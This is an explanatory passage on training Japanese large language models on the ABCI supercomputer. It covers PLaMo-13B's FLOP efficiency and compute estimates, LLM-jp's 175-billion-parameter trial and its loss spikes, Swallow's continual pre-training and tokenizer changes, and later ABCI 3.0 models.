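The run reached a FLOP efficiency of 41.0 percent. Preferred Networks compared this with 37.5 percent for GPT-NeoX-20B, trained on 96 GPUs of the same type, and 46.5 percent for Meta's LLaMA-65B, trained on 2,048 A100s with twice the memory. It suspected that the smaller memory, longer input texts and remaining inefficiencies in its own code explained the gap with LLaMA-65B.

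FLOP efficiency makes it possible to check the reported duration with a standard estimate:

training time = (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (number of GPUs × peak speed per GPU × FLOP efficiency)

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. About two of them, a multiplication and an addition, are used to predict the next token, and about four to compute the gradients. PLaMo-13B therefore needed about 1.09 × 10²³ operations. If 480 GPUs each run at 41 percent of their 312-teraflop peak, they perform about 61 petaflops together, and the training would take 21 days.

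That estimate fits "nearly one month" but leaves about a week unexplained. The formula omits some of the work, mainly the part that grows with the length of the input. Restarts and checks would also take time, but the company published no log of interruptions. If the run lasted 28 days, the GPUs averaged about 30 percent of peak over the whole period.

The benchmark results were mixed. On JSQuAD, a Japanese reading test, PLaMo-13B scored 70.6, the same as Japanese StableLM Alpha 7B, a model about half its size. On JCommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, it scored 53.4, compared with 75.9 for the smaller model. In English it was roughly level with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and mostly behind the 13-billion one. Preferred Networks admitted that a model of about half the size could match PLaMo-13B in either language alone. The company claimed one of the best results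 in the world for both languages combined, among models of similar size.

These scores depend heavily on how the tester asks the questions. Preferred Networks raised StableLM's JCommonsenseQA score from 27.7 by trying a different prompt, which was fair-minded because it made its own model look worse by comparison. Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) tested PLaMo-13B on the same question set by another method in *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, and it scored 22.7. Guessing among the five answers would give about 20.

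Preferred Networks could probably have trained the model without ABCI, but much more slowly. It had already used 128 A100s on MN-2 for about a month of preparation. If the company could have spared those GPUs, the final run would have taken 77 days at the same efficiency.

### LLM-jp's 175-billion-parameter trial

LLM-jp trained its finished models of 2023 and 2024 listed below on other machines, although its name often comes up in connection with ABCI.

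| Model | Machine | Training tokens | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-13B v1.0 | mdx, 96 A100s | about 300 billion | October 2023 |
| 175-billion-parameter trial | ABCI A nodes | unknown | no release found |
| LLM-jp-13B v2.0 | mdx, 128 A100s | about 255 billion | April 2024 |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | Google Cloud, then SAKURA Internet | 2.1 trillion | December 2024 |
| LLM-jp-4, 8 and 32 billion | ABCI 3.0 | about 11.7 trillion | fiscal 2025 |

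The mdx platform is a public cloud separate from ABCI. Nine universities and two research institutes run it jointly. One of the institutes is AIST, which adds to the confusion between mdx and ABCI. The mdx servers have the same 40 GB A100s as ABCI's A nodes.

LLM-jp turned to ABCI because mdx was too small for its next goal. In October 2023, the project planned to start training a model of about 175 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens by March and to finish in the first half of the next fiscal year. Suzuki (2023), in *LLM-jpでの活動*, noted that this would be hard on mdx and that the project had to find other computers.

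NII's *Development of the Large Language Model "LLM-jp-13B" with 13 Billion Parameters* announced that work on the large model had begun on ABCI that month, and noted that nobody in Japan had yet built or released one of that size. A year later Kurohashi (2024), NII's director, listed the ABCI run under November 2023 as a "training trial". The later description is more realistic. Tokyo Tech and its partners, in an October 2023 presentation, listed 480 A100s for 60 days among the project's resources. At 40 percent efficiency, 480 A100s need about 61 days to train a 175-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, the amount used for GPT-3. The award was just about large enough for that if nothing went wrong and Swallow used none of the time, but it was not large enough for 2 trillion tokens.

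The trial exposed a problem with loss spikes. *Loss* measures a model's prediction error and should fall during training, but in a spike it suddenly shoots up. This happens when the gradients become extremely large, so that the next adjustment throws the parameters far off course. Oda (2025), in *LLM-jp-3 and beyond*, explained that deep networks and large adjustments (a high "learning rate") make spikes more likely. A model usually recovers from a single spike, but many in close succession tend to ruin the run. Developers can't avoid the problem by choosing a very low learning rate, because training would take too long.

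LLM-jp had met no loss spikes that it could not resolve with its first 13-billion-parameter model. The project's paper, *LLM-jp* (2024), lists loss spikes among the problems found in the ABCI trial, which used a GPT-3-type design, and says the team was preparing countermeasures. It was useful to learn this before a much more expensive run. Suzuki told a symposium in September 2024 that lessons from small models often fail to carry over to models above 100 billion parameters, and that few organisations had built a model that large.

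It is unclear how far the trial got, because no count of the tokens it processed turned up, nor any record of what happened to its checkpoints. This is surprising, since LLM-jp's policy is to publish everything, including its failures. It also makes the trial's value hard to judge. A few days of training could have been enough to reveal the spikes, and most of a 60-day award would be a lot of computing time to use for that result.

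In April 2024 LLM-jp started again with a model of 172 billion parameters and a newer design based on Llama 2. METI's GENIAC programme, which supports generative AI developers, paid for training on the first 0.4 trillion tokens on Google Cloud. By the time NII published *Full-Scratch Learning of a Large Language Model with Approximately 172 billion Parameters*, the team had reached 0.7 trillion tokens on machines from SAKURA Internet, a Japanese cloud company.

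The ABCI trial did not prevent a serious mistake in LLM-jp's new 172-billion-parameter run. LLM-jp had copied an optimizer setting, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, from Meta's report on Llama 2, but the published value was a thousand times too large for training big models. In a comparison, training was three times as fast with the correct value. *Collaborative Development of Foundation Models at Japanese Academia* (Oda, 2025) reports that the team had to restart the run and finished it on 13 December 2024.

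The finished model needed far more compute than ABCI had offered in 2023. Training its 172 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens would have taken 480 A100s about 419 days at 40 percent efficiency. Even the largest award under the 2024 program, all 120 A nodes for 140 days, would have been enough for only about 1.4 trillion tokens. Preferred Networks also used Google Cloud, with GENIAC support, for a 100-billion-parameter model in 2024, according to its slides for a Google Cloud event.

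### Swallow

The Swallow team used continual pre-training, which trains an existing model further on new text and takes less computation than training one from scratch. The team started from Llama 2, which performed well in English but had only about 0.1 percent Japanese in its training data. Tokyo Tech and AIST trained its 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions on about another 100 billion tokens each and released the results in December 2023.

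Nine tenths of the new text was Japanese, almost all of it from a corpus that the team had extracted from 63.4 billion archived web pages. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues, 2024) describes that corpus. The other tenth of the text was English, half from web pages and half from scientific papers. A network that trains only on new material can lose what it learned before, and including some English reduces that loss. The team had also tried equal parts of Japanese and English for about 20 billion tokens, but the nine-to-one mix did slightly better on Japanese tests. The team lacked the budget to test other ratios.

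The team also changed how the model divides Japanese text into tokens. Llama 2's vocabulary lacks many common Japanese characters and represents each missing one as three separate bytes. The seven-character phrase 吾輩は猫である ("I am a cat", the title of a famous novel) becomes 13 tokens. Tokyo Tech's *日本語に強い大規模言語モデル「Swallow」を公開* (2023) reports that adding 16,000 Japanese tokens cut the length of Japanese text to 56.2 percent of what it had been. (Fujii and colleagues built a vocabulary of up to 16,000 items but count only 11,176 actual additions.)

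Training and text generation both take time in proportion to the number of tokens, so the same amount of computing now covered about 1.8 times as much Japanese text. The new tokens had no learned values, so the team started each one at the average of the values for the old tokens it replaced. Summarisation was the only task on which models with the added tokens did consistently worse than models trained without them, by about 5 to 15 percent.

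The table shows average scores before and after the extra training. The node-days are calculated from the operation counts and speeds that Fujii and colleagues published.

| Model size | FLOP efficiency | A node-days | Japanese average | English average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 43.0% | 54 | 32.0 → 39.4 | 49.0 → 44.0 |
| 13 billion | 45.8% | 95 | 39.6 → 46.3 | 54.0 → 49.2 |
| 70 billion | 50.6% | 458 | 48.3 → 55.3 | 62.7 → 60.4 |

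The average Japanese score rose by about 7 points at every model size, and the largest model lost the least English ability. The biggest gains were on factual questions, with the 7-billion-parameter model rising from 34.1 to 59.7 on NIILC, a set of encyclopedia-style questions. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 billion tokens, but scores were still rising at 100 billion. Okazaki and colleagues found gains of 6.6 to 8.1 points when they included two models from the French company Mistral, so the method does not depend on anything peculiar to Llama 2.

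All three models together took about 600 node-days, a sixth of what a block of 60 nodes provides in 60 days. At the 2023 price for reserved nodes, that would cost about 14 million yen. The 13-billion-parameter Swallow model needed about a thirteenth of PLaMo-13B's calculated computing time, but it averaged 46.3 on the Japanese tests, compared with 29.2 for PLaMo-13B.

Fujii and colleagues conclude that continual pre-training gives better results with less computing than training from scratch. This is true for a Japanese team that can start from Llama 2, but the comparison leaves out Meta's own training run of 2 trillion tokens. Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter version already averaged 39.6 in Japanese before its further training on ABCI, so about 10 points of Swallow's 17-point lead over PLaMo-13B came from Meta's training and 7 from the work in Japan.

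### How much of this was due to the machine

Training speed is a better basis for judging ABCI than benchmark scores, which are almost no help because they depend on the data, the starting model and the test method. The same training on another machine would have produced much the same model. Efficiencies of 41 to 51 percent are respectable next to the runs that Preferred Networks chose for comparison. They also show that the A nodes could keep large language models supplied with data, which the ResNet-50 results had left in doubt.

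But mdx did about as well per GPU. LLM-jp measured 170,000 tokens per second for its first 13-billion-parameter model on 96 A100s, which is 44 percent of peak by the six-operations formula. Fujii and colleagues count some operations that the formula omits, and by the formula alone their 13-billion-parameter run drops to about 38 percent. The models and software differed, so this doesn't prove that mdx was faster, but it suggests that ABCI's advantage was the number of GPUs a team could use at once. LLM-jp had wanted 128 GPUs for that first run on mdx, but a network fault limited it to 96, while Preferred Networks used five times as many on ABCI.

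The network probably helped with that, though the evidence is indirect. Fujii (2025) credited the A nodes' full-bisection network with removing the communication bottleneck, in slides from a 2024 conference talk (*情報処理学会-全国大会2024-大規模言語モデルの分散並列学習*). The slides compare the Swallow team's method, which divides the model both within and between layers, with FSDP, a widely used version of ZeRO stage 3. At 7 billion parameters, both ran at 134 teraflops per GPU. At 70 billion, the team's method reached 158 and FSDP only 87, so the choice of software nearly doubled the speed on the same hardware. Measuring the network's share would require running the same job on ABCI and on a machine with a weaker network, which nobody appears to have done.

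ABCI's reliability is also hard to assess. LLM-jp reported that its first model took 26 days to train on mdx and would have taken about 21 without interruptions, but the ABCI teams published no comparable figures. They had little reason to discuss breakdowns, since AIST had given them scarce computing time and, in Swallow's case, was a co-developer.

### Later models on ABCI 3.0

Developers have since used ABCI 3.0 to complete a larger model than the one LLM-jp attempted in 2023. ABCI's *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築* describes a 208-billion-parameter Japanese model that the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology trained from scratch, and three smaller ones from its joint research with Preferred Networks. LLM-jp also returned to ABCI to train LLM-jp-4 from scratch. By the six-operations formula, the 8-billion-parameter version took about five times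 as much computing as PLaMo-13B. It scored 7.54 on the Japanese MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 7.82, according to NII's results summary. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored 7.29.
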